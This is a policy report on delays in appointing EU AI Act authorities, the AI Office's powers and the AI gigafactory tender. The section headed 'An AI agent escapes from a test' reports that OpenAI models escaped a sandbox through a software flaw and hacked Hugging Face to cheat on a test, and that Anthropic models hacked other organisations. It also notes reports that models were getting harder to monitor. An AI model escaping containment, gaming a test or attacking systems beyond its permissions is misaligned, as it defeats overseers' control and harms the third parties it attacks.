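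### What the Commission can do about a late government

The Commission's formal remedy is an infringement procedure under Articles 258 and 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and it decides for itself whether to start one. The steps are these:

1. The Commission usually contacts the government informally and asks it to put the matter right.
2. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice that sets out the suspected breach. The government normally has two months to reply.
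3. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which explains why it considers the country in breach and sets a date for compliance, again usually two months away.
4. If the country still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can rule that the country has broken EU law.
5. If the country ignores the judgment, the Commission can, after another formal letter, return to the court and ask for a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both.

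A government that appoints its authorities late faces a financial penalty only at the last step of the legal process. The treaty lets the court impose a penalty in its first judgment only when a government has failed to report the laws it needs to carry out a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so a government without a regulator can lose in court once and still pay nothing. These cases often take years, and a government can end one at any point by adopting the missing national measure.

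There is no sign that the Commission had opened a case over these appointments by November 2026. In April, eight months after the deadline, the Commission still wrote on its page only that it "may launch" a procedure, and 陈's account of the POLITICO report mentions no case. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Commission announces infringement decisions in large batches and a first letter to a small country can attract little notice.

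The Commission's documented response was to remind governments and offer help. The email that carried Roberto Viola's letter of June 2025 to the governments had the subject line "Courtesy reminder", and in the letter the Commission offered two named officials to help with the appointments and the national laws. It had responded in the same way when Italy and Hungary failed to name fundamental rights bodies in 2024. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission was "in contact with both member states and supporting them". By June 2026 all 27 countries had named such bodies.

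That earlier success is only a partial guide, because appointing a market surveillance authority often means passing a law and finding the money. A friendly reminder is less likely to get a finance ministry or a divided coalition to act. A letter of formal notice might have helped a willing minister persuade reluctant colleagues, with little effort from the Commission.

The Commission may have held back because most governments were late, and it would have had to start about two dozen cases at once or explain why it had singled out a few. From late 2025 it was also asking the same governments to agree to amendments that postponed parts of the Act. Prosecuting them for lateness then would have been awkward, though no Commission official is on record as giving this reason.

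### Sixteen or six?

The first reason to count sixteen countries is that a provisional decision does not meet the legal duty to appoint authorities. For example, Viola's letter also asked for the national legal basis of each market surveillance authority's powers, and a government whose bill is still in parliament cannot give a final answer.

Cullen International found that every pending national bill in its survey would designate authorities, define their powers and set out sanctions. Until such a bill passes, a company that receives an order from a provisional authority has an obvious ground for challenging it, because the authority's powers are not yet defined in law. Provisional choices can also be undone. Denmark's bill lapsed with an election. Portugal's government announced its market surveillance authority in September 2025 but had still not identified a notifying authority in June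 2026.

The case for counting only six countries is that "missing" suggests no authority had been identified, and the other ten had a known candidate. A Spanish company with a question about the AI Act could call AESIA, but a Croatian company had no equivalent. Existing regulators also keep their powers under other laws, such as those on product safety and data protection, while they wait for new powers.

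Sixteen governments had not met their obligation to appoint authorities formally, and their regulators could not act under the AI Act with full legal authority. But not all sixteen countries lacked a regulator. Of the Commission's six countries, only Bulgaria and Croatia had no publicly known candidate by June 2026. A Hungarian decree and a Slovak draft law had named authorities, and Austria and Belgium had each pointed to a telecoms regulator.

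## What the missing authorities changed once enforcement began in August 2026

Before August 2026 a national AI regulator had little to enforce beyond the AI Act's bans, so not having one made little practical difference. That changed on 2 August, the Act's general start date. In a country such as Croatia, which had chosen no authority, people could turn only to the AI Office. What they lost depended on which rule a company broke and who was responsible for enforcing it.

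### Who supervises what

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained software at the core of a product, and a system is the product itself, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Article 88 lets only the Commission enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and requires it to give this work to the AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot open its own case.

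According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these companies must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

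Supervising AI systems was originally mainly the job of national authorities. The old wording of Article 75, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* prints alongside the new, let the AI Office "monitor and supervise" a system only if one company had developed both the system and its underlying model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, moved work from national authorities to the Office less than a week before enforcement began. It made the Office "exclusively competent" for such systems from 27 July 2026 and also gave it sole charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

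The transfer covers many of the AI products that Europeans use most. PPC Land lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's store and Google Search among the platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus gives the need for coherence and the reach of these products as reasons for the transfer. It does not mention the missing national authorities as a reason, although the transfer made their absence matter less.

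National authorities still supervise a large share of AI:

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the company that developed its model, such as ChatGPT | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| AI in a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system from a company that did not develop the underlying model | National authority |
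| A business or public body that uses another company's system | National authority |

The exceptions cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities remain responsible for these even when one company developed both the model and the system.

The AI Office can request documents from a company, obtain access to its model to evaluate it and require the company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

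The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and some additional ones. Its officials can enter and seal business premises, and it can make a company's promises legally binding. It can also charge a company that defies an order up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Which rules applied in November 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the supervision of high-risk AI, which will be the largest part of the national authorities' work. It also set the dates for several smaller changes.

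| Rule | Start date | In force in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as those on manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | In part |
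| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No |
| At least one national "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | No |

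Sixteen governments would have entered the autumn with no formally appointed authority to supervise recruitment software and other sensitive uses if the rules for those uses had not been postponed. After the postponement, their authorities would have had mainly the bans and the transparency rules to enforce.

The high-risk rules for sensitive uses have been postponed by 16 months, but the delay will be much longer for some products. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will fall under them only if their design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its design remains the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

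### A complaint from Croatia

Suppose that in November 2026 a woman in Croatia spends half an hour arguing with an online shop's customer service and later learns that she was talking to a chatbot. A Croatian software firm built it on an American company's model and did not make it disclose that it was a machine.

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone complain to the "relevant market surveillance authority" about a suspected breach, but Croatia had not chosen one. A Croatian user with a complaint about a chatbot could try the AI Office's online form. However, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the Office alone supervises, which excludes this chatbot because the company that built it used another company's model.

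The Office would tell her that the complaint fell outside its remit. With her consent, it could refer the complaint to the national authority, but Croatia had none. Nobody in Croatia could investigate the firm under the AI Act, so a fine under the Act was practically impossible. She could still turn to a consumer or data protection body, but those bodies enforce their own laws, not the chatbot rule. If the firm also sold the chatbot in Germany, the German regulator could act, but only in the German market.

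If the chatbot had been ChatGPT, she could have complained to the AI Office in Croatian, giving her name, the country and a description of what happened. The Office could then have investigated OpenAI and fined it, so Croatia's missing authority would have made almost no difference.

A complaint about a banned practice could be harder to resolve. An employer might, for example, use software to read its staff's emotions, which the Act has prohibited since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. Because the employer uses the software but doesn't provide it, it falls under national supervision whoever made the product. The AI Office could at most pursue the provider, and only if the product was within its remit. Where the national authority was missing, the employer could continue without facing an investigation under the AI Act, even though breaches of the bans carry the Act's highest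 fines.

In a country with a provisional authority, such as Spain, she would at least have known where to write. Denmark apparently had an authority for the bans but not for the new transparency rules, so she could have sent it her complaint about the employer but not the one about the shop's chatbot.

Some of these complaints may only have been delayed. Companies' duties under the Act apply even where a government has appointed no authority, so a new authority could investigate a breach that was continuing when it was appointed. It would probably struggle to fine a company for conduct that had ended before the country adopted its penalty rules.

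### An AI agent escapes from a test

National authorities had a much smaller role in the incidents that dominated the AI news that summer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

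Suppose such an agent reaches computers in Austria, which had no authority either. The company is American, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers any provider, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks that the most advanced providers must address, and only the AI Office can enforce those duties. Even with a fully staffed regulator, Austria could only have asked the Commission to act. Austrian police and cybersecurity officials could still respond to the break-in under other laws.

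The Commission did act on the real incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, the Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

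The Commission also asked more questions in November. It wanted details of the incidents and their effect on the EU, and information about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month, although the decision might slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

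The main legal obstacle was the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers questioned whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it still could, because an escape could show that the company had failed to assess risks properly during its internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it escaped.

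National authorities can still help the AI Office in smaller ways. If a company obstructs an inspection of a system that the Office supervises, the national authority must assist, with the police if necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf or, if the authority agrees, borrow its experts. The Office loses this help in a country without an authority. There is no sign that the Office needed such help with OpenAI or Anthropic, since by early December it had only asked for information.

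### The AI Office's own shortage of staff

The Commission also had a capacity problem. Stan put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people a few days before the new powers took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* cites a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 across the Office. The New York Times reported in September that the safety unit had about 40. The three figures for safety staff probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

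Another 38 people were supposed to join the Office. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, presented the expansion as already under way, but Tech Policy Press described the posts as a Commission proposal. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

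Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI oversight. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The current total of 145 covers all six of the Office's teams, so the two figures are not comparable. Even if all 38 extra people joined the safety team, it would have 76, less than half the number Pour Demain recommended.

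The information requests showed that a small unit can still make demands of a large company. Judging the replies is harder because officials need enough technical knowledge to tell whether a company has fixed the problem. According to Lawfare, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), but the panel does not replace full-time investigators.

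Touzet argued in an interview with Tech Policy Press that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The Digital Omnibus makes that harder, because the Office now also has to handle public complaints about chatbots and about AI on the largest platforms.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. His criticism, which Uuk reported on 6 October, came before the information requests became public and was aimed at the Commission, not at the governments that had missed their deadlines.

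### Was it a gap in AI safety?

The best argument for calling the missing appointments a safety gap is that most people are far more likely to encounter an employer's monitoring software or a shop's chatbot than an escaped agent. If "AI safety" includes protection from manipulation, covert surveillance and deception, the gap was real, because only the national authority can enforce the Act for many products and for most organisations that use them.

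The late appointments also contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules, so people in countries that had appointed their authorities on time lost protection too. Some of that protection may not return for years because products already on the market are exempt. The governments' share of the blame is uncertain, since the technical standards were also late and the EU might have postponed the rules anyway.

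Those who reject the label can point out that the governments' critics usually use "AI safety" to mean cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for those risks in general-purpose models. If all sixteen governments had finished their appointments in 2025, the Commission would still have had the same small safety team and the same doubts about the research exemption when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. National authorities also had less to do in November 2026, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and ChatGPT was the AI Office's responsibility.

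On the evidence up to early December, the second argument is stronger for advanced models and the first for nearly everything else. The missing authorities left consumers, workers and fundamental rights less protected, mainly in the countries that were late. The weaknesses in the EU's oversight of OpenAI and Anthropic had other causes, and appointing the authorities would not have fixed them.

The enforcement gap grew on 2 December 2026, when the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The ban covers apps that "undress" people in ordinary photographs. If a small developer builds such an app on another company's model, enforcement falls to a national authority. A victim in a country without that authority could still go to the police if the images broke criminal law, but had no regulator to enforce the new ban against the developer.

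## The AI gigafactory plan, from the pledge of February 2025 to the tender of July 2026

The gigafactory plan, the other commitment in POLITICO's report, concerns investment rather than supervision. It began on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Ursula von der Leyen launched the InvestAI scheme. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) included a new €20 billion European fund for gigafactories in the €200 billion total.

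In EU announcements, "mobilise" covers money that the EU hopes others will invest. Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) puts InvestAI's own part at €50 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. The Commission's first contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, such as those for research and digital technology. The EU budget would take on some of the risk to attract other investors.

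The number of sites was unclear from the start. The Commission's announcement mentions four gigafactories, while Open Future and later press reports give four or five.

Von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, a single European physics laboratory that governments fund together. The scheme that emerged is privately led and spread over several sites, so it does not look much like CERN.

### What a gigafactory contains

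*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle the whole life of a very large AI model, from development to "large-scale inference", which means running the finished model for many users. Besides chips, it needs storage, fast networks, secure cloud access, specialist support and sustainable energy and water systems.

The EU already had a network of smaller AI factories, which use public supercomputers and offer free support to start-ups and other small companies. There were 19 by July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The regulation's preamble describes even the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory.

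EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) use JUPITER as the benchmark for that ratio. JUPITER is a supercomputer in Germany with the capacity of about 24,000 H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A full gigafactory must therefore have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at a medium-sized site and 100,000 at a large one.

The tender's minimum of 75,000 is measured in units of performance equal to one H100 chip, so the number of physical chips can be much lower. For a chip that is not on EuroHPC's own list, the score combines memory bandwidth with computing speed at several levels of numerical precision, and is then divided by the H100's score of 501.08. A newer chip with a score of about 1,002 counts as two, so 37,500 of them would meet the minimum. The 2025 pledge described around 100,000 latest-generation chips at each site. Bidders are still expected to install current hardware,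 but they could meet the tender's minimum with far fewer chips than the pledge implied.

The tender specifications set a minimum of 120 megawatts for the computing equipment at a medium-sized gigafactory and 150 at a large one, though bidders can propose less if they can justify it. A site therefore does not need the gigawatt of power that The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* gave as the figure shortly before the tender.

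### From 76 proposals to about ten bidding groups

In the spring of 2025 the Commission invited companies and investors to express interest in the gigafactories. By the 20 June deadline it had received 76 responses, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Together the respondents expected to buy at least three million of the latest AI chips.

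The proposals were not binding. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion, but that not all of the proposals would necessarily go ahead (Euronews, 2025). The Commission planned to open the formal call in the last quarter of 2025.

It could not have kept to that date, because EuroHPC did not yet have the legal power to support gigafactories. The Commission proposed the necessary change on 15 July 2025, and governments then spent months rewriting it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) lists their main changes, which introduced a joint procurement agreement between EuroHPC and participating countries, allowed one gigafactory to spread over several sites or countries, and tightened the conditions for companies from outside the scheme. The Council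 adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026.

The start of the call was repeatedly delayed. In early December 2025, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that it had slipped to the beginning of 2026. EuroHPC JU guidance then gave the date as "February 2026 or later" and said that the procurement agreement had to be in place first. The next date was in May, which The Next Web reported had been moved to July.

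Maria Nowicka, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said of the delays, "I think I've lost count". A Commission spokesperson replied that approval of the call would follow "shortly after thorough preparations". The tender opened on 30 July 2026, at least seven months later than the Commission had planned.

The Next Web reported that about 70 companies had initially shown interest, but by then only about ten groups were likely to bid. At least two were reconsidering because the project might become much smaller. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had lost enthusiasm because the procedure was long and complex, and it was building its own data centre south of Berlin. Telefónica was considering a stake of only 10% to 15% in a Spanish bid.

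This is the only available account of the narrowing, and it probably overstates the loss of interest. The early figure counts companies or loose proposals, while the later one counts groups of several companies, and some of the original respondents may have combined into such groups. The Next Web also reported a limit of one bid per country, which would have ruled out many of the 60 proposed sites even if every investor had stayed interested.

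### The tender of 30 July 2026

The tender provides for up to seven gigafactories, two more than the Commission had planned. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) attributes the increase to strong interest from governments and industry. The sites fall into two groups, or "lots", and each site develops in two phases.

| | Lot 1, medium-sized | Lot 2, large |
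|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400 million, not guaranteed | Up to €800 million, not guaranteed |
| Countries offering to host a site | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
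| Countries offering only to contribute | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | None |

A medium-sized site would be about as powerful in phase 1 as JUPITER, an AI factory, and would become a gigafactory only in phase 2. At the minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2.

The 18 countries in the table signed the joint procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia did not. Signing had little to do with a country's record on the AI Act. Of the six countries that had chosen no AI authority by November, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia signed, while Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria did not.

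A single company or a group of companies, public bodies and investors can bid. EuroHPC JU prefers that a group set up a new company for the purpose before bidding. Each bid needs a coordinator to lead the project and a host organisation to operate the site. Both must be legally based in the EU, and EU entities or citizens must control the coordinator.

The rules are looser for other partners, which can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States, Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The regulation lets EuroHPC restrict or exclude outside companies whose participation would harm the EU's security or autonomy. In March, the organisation EAIF (2026) had urged EuroHPC to apply this safeguard "rigorously". The tender does so for the coordinator and for core technical work, which bidders may not subcontract to companies outside the EU, but it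 allows American partners and investors.

Independent experts help EuroHPC score the bids on technical quality, likely impact, finances, scale and price. EuroHPC's governing board then ranks the bids and offers contracts from the top of the list until the money runs out. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027. They would then have up to 18 months to start operating, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target.

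### How the €30 billion adds up

The Commission presented the plan as an investment of more than €30 billion. The EU and national governments would split the public third equally.

| Source | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget | €1 billion | Up to €4 billion | Up to €5 billion |
| National governments | At least €1 billion | About €4 billion, to match the EU | About €5 billion |
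| Private investors | | | At least €20 billion |
| All sources | | | About €30 billion |

Only the phase 1 money was firm. The EU's further €4 billion depended on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments were still disputing in November, and national contributions to phase 2 were only indicative. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) noted on the day of the launch that the EU had committed about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion.

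The Next Web had reported before the tender that only two of the five sites then planned could receive money before 2028. In July EuroHPC offered all seven sites a first payment by keeping each one small. This probably made the scheme easier for governments to accept, since more of them could hope to host a site. But each project must now start small and wait for the next EU budget before it can count on public money to expand.

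The regulation also caps the EU's share at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a large gigafactory would need about €5.9 billion of eligible equipment to receive the full €1 billion. The specifications give an estimated total cost of €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. A large site at the lower end of that range could not receive the full €1 billion, even if the next EU budget included all the money.

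National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, so the two together normally cover up to about 34% of the equipment cost. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the building and all the running costs.

The €20 billion in the February 2025 pledge was the size of a European fund for gigafactories, while the €20 billion in the July 2026 tender was the amount that private investors were expected to add.

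### Paying for computing time in advance

The EU and the governments will sign contracts to buy computing time from the winners instead of giving them building grants. Payments will start when each gigafactory opens. Earlier guidance from EuroHPC JU would have let bidders choose between this arrangement and money upfront, but the tender offers only the purchase contract.

Suppose a consortium in Poland wins a medium-sized project and signs its contract in March 2027. It borrows money, buys chips and has until September 2028 to open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents. The EU then pays €100 million over five years, and Poland pays at least as much. The consortium therefore has to raise all the money for construction itself, but a bank may be more willing to lend to it because the EU and Poland, both reliable customers, have already agreed to buy part of the capacity.

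In phase 1, half of what the public buyers purchase from a medium-sized site is a managed platform for developing and training models, and the other half is access to ready-made models and AI tools. For a large site, the split is 60% to 40%. The regulation makes the EU's share of the computing time free for public bodies and for small companies' own innovation work. Each government decides how to use the time it has bought.

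This arrangement makes every bid depend on a national budget. Article 12b of the regulation requires a government to promise, before the call opens, to pay its share of any gigafactory that EuroHPC selects in its territory. Under the specifications, EuroHPC will evaluate a bid only if the host country has sent a formal commitment letter. Without that letter, the Polish consortium would be ineligible, regardless of its design, prices or site.

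Other countries can help the host country pay. For instance, two governments could meet a €200 million requirement by contributing €120 million and €80 million. But a contributing country must tie its money to one host country, according to *Presentation of the AIGF Call for Tenders*, a set of slides that is not legally binding. On the day the tender opened, France promised to buy €100 million of computing time from a project in France, the minimum for a medium-sized site in phase 1.

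The sums are small for a national budget, but the promise is awkward for a finance ministry, which has to commit money before it knows which consortium will win, what the final price will be or whether EuroHPC will choose a site in its country. If EuroHPC chooses no site there, the government pays nothing. Under the guidance, governments should not discuss future bids with particular consortia, and they have no role in the evaluation.

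EuroHPC knew that some governments would be late, so its guidance let a country that had not yet adopted its 2026 budget make a provisional commitment, as long as a firm one followed six weeks before bidding closed. That would have been 1 October under the original closing date of 12 November. The version of the specifications dated 28 July, two days before the launch, still had a blank page where the national sums were to appear. EuroHPC published the list of national sums with the tender, but later extended the deadline, citing unfinished national budget procedures.

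The earlier delays had also made the EU's pandemic recovery fund harder to use. Governments could pay their share from the fund only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, 32 days after the tender opened.

### Will there be enough customers?

Public buyers will take only part of each gigafactory's capacity, so the consortium must sell the rest. Tim Höttges, head of Deutsche Telekom, said his company would join only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand, according to The Next Web. Deutsche Telekom stood to benefit from such guarantees, but its hesitation is still informative because it was one of the companies that had considered leading a German bid.

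Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, sees signs in the tender that European demand may be too weak at first. The specifications allow "hyperscalers", giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, to be early anchor customers.

The European Commission says Europe's problem is a shortage of computing power. Its page on the plan describes a "critical deficit" that prevents European companies from competing. EuroHPC requires bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and to explain how they would avoid relying on a few large customers.

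Both sides could be right. A start-up may badly need cheap computing time but be unable to sign the long contract that would persuade a bank to finance a data centre. The 76 expressions of interest came from companies that wanted to build gigafactories, so they are little evidence of how many customers would pay to use one.

It is also unclear whether the subsidy is needed. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, announced up to €75 billion for data centres in France alone, more than twice the total for all seven gigafactories. The Commission says its money is meant to attract private investment and was never intended to cover the full cost. A better argument for the scheme may be that the gigafactories will have to reserve free computing time from the EU's share for researchers, hospitals and small companies, which private data centres are not obliged to do.

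### Nvidia chips and American customers

eWeek notes that Europe imports most of its advanced AI chips, and the tender measures capacity in units of an Nvidia product. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the gigafactories. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes these letters as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. Much of the private money meant to support European sovereignty is therefore likely to go to American suppliers.

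EuroHPC replies that the H100 is only a unit of comparison and that bidders may choose other chips. The Commission expects the gigafactories' large and predictable demand to encourage European companies to design AI processors and, eventually, to manufacture them. That could happen, but the tender does little to ensure it, since bidders "may" propose European chips if they consider them good enough but do not have to. The software requirement is firmer, since each bidder is expected to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within four years of opening.

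Open Future's main objection is that the scheme could strengthen the large foreign companies on which Europe wants to depend less. A hyperscaler that rents part of a gigafactory can run its own services there, and those services may be exempt from the tender's general sovereignty conditions.

The specifications contain several safeguards against this. Data from the gigafactory's core operations must stay in the EU, and its managers must be able to screen all users, including a hyperscaler's customers. A public body of the Commission and the paying governments must approve major changes of ownership and any sensitive access agreement with a non-EU company. These rules give Europe real control over the site, but much less over what a foreign cloud company does there for its own customers.

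Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, called the plan's national structure "completely stupid", although Mistral was in talks to join a €10 billion French bid at the time. He wanted a much larger project on a European scale. The tender partly meets his objection by allowing one gigafactory to have sites in several countries. But each host government still has to commit money for the site on its own territory, so a cross-border bid depends on several national budgets.

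Open Future also questions whether Europe needs such large facilities. Building them before the demand exists is a bet that EU companies and researchers will want to train and run very large models. The two phases limit how much the EU could lose if that demand doesn't appear, because it has so far committed only a fifth of its possible €5 billion. They also require a consortium to plan a full-sized gigafactory while the public money for most of it is still uncertain.

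## How the gigafactory deadline was moved twice, October to December 2026

Consortia originally had until 12 November 2026 to submit bids to build a gigafactory. EuroHPC changed that date twice in about two weeks. After the second change, bids were due on 3 December for the large sites (Lot 2) and on 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones (Lot 1).

### The two extensions

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that bids were now due on 3 December, three weeks later than planned. The Spanish news site linked the extension to the absence of bids. That absence is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders still had three weeks before the original deadline and little to gain from submitting early. EuroHPC's own reason for this first extension is not on record.

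The second change came about two weeks later. In a notice updated on 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the closing date for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 but kept 3 December for Lot 2. It said governments needed more time for their "national budgetary procedures" and for sending in their promises to pay.

Some press coverage did not mention that the new deadline differed by lot. Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) described a single move from 12 November to 4 February, and 陈's summary of the POLITICO report also described a move from November to February. This was accurate for the Czech Republic, which had chosen Lot 1. But for Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, the five countries offering to host a large site, the extension was three weeks instead of twelve.

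In its notice of 5 November, EuroHPC also said that, for "technical reasons", it had discarded every draft and finished bid in its online system, including those for Lot 2. It told bidders to enter them again through new links. The tender documents stayed the same, so bidders did not have to rewrite their proposals, but an application can run to 300 pages, and Lot 2 bidders had only four weeks left.

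### Which deadline did governments miss?

The closing date applies to bidders, and governments do not bid, so they could not miss it. Their task is to promise the national share of the money, and EuroHPC relaxed the timing of that promise as the project went on.

The EuroHPC regulation required governments to make their commitments before the call opened on 30 July, but early guidance from EuroHPC JU let those without a 2026 budget confirm theirs six weeks before bidding closed. By June, EuroHPC JU had extended this exception to all governments. Its non-binding slides, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), described national commitments as "indicative" at the launch and "binding and firm" six weeks before the closing date.

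It is unclear whether the six-week rule formally applied to the final tender. EuroHPC JU's specifications mention "firm commitment letters" for phase 1 but give no date for them in the budget section or the timetable. The timetable lists only the launch, the last day for questions and the closing date for bids. A rule for governments would fit better in the joint procurement agreement, which 18 countries signed with EuroHPC, than in instructions for companies.

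If EuroHPC kept the rule, each closing date implies a separate date for governments:

| Closing date for bids | Where it applied | Firm commitments due six weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | Both lots, until the first extension | 1 October 2026 |
| 3 December 2026 | Both lots at first, then only Lot 2 | 22 October 2026 |
| 4 February 2027 | Lot 1 | 24 December 2026 |

Going by these dates, the first extension gave late governments almost no extra time. Economía Digital reported it on 22 October, three weeks after the original deadline for commitments and on the day of the new one. Two weeks later, EuroHPC was still waiting for commitments, so at least one government had probably missed both deadlines. That would explain why the second extension came so soon after the first.

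If the six-week rule did not apply, the practical deadline was the closing date, because EuroHPC would not evaluate a bid without a letter from the host country. In that case EuroHPC acted before anyone had missed the deadline, presumably because it could see that some letters would not arrive in time. Governments were behind either way, but they missed a fixed date in October only if the rule applied. Under a strict reading of the regulation, any government without a commitment on 30 July was late from the start, although EuroHPC had chosen to accept provisional promises.

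### How many governments were late?

EuroHPC has not named the late governments, and no public list shows which governments had turned their first offers into firm commitments. The evidence, including the two extensions, does not establish that many governments were behind.

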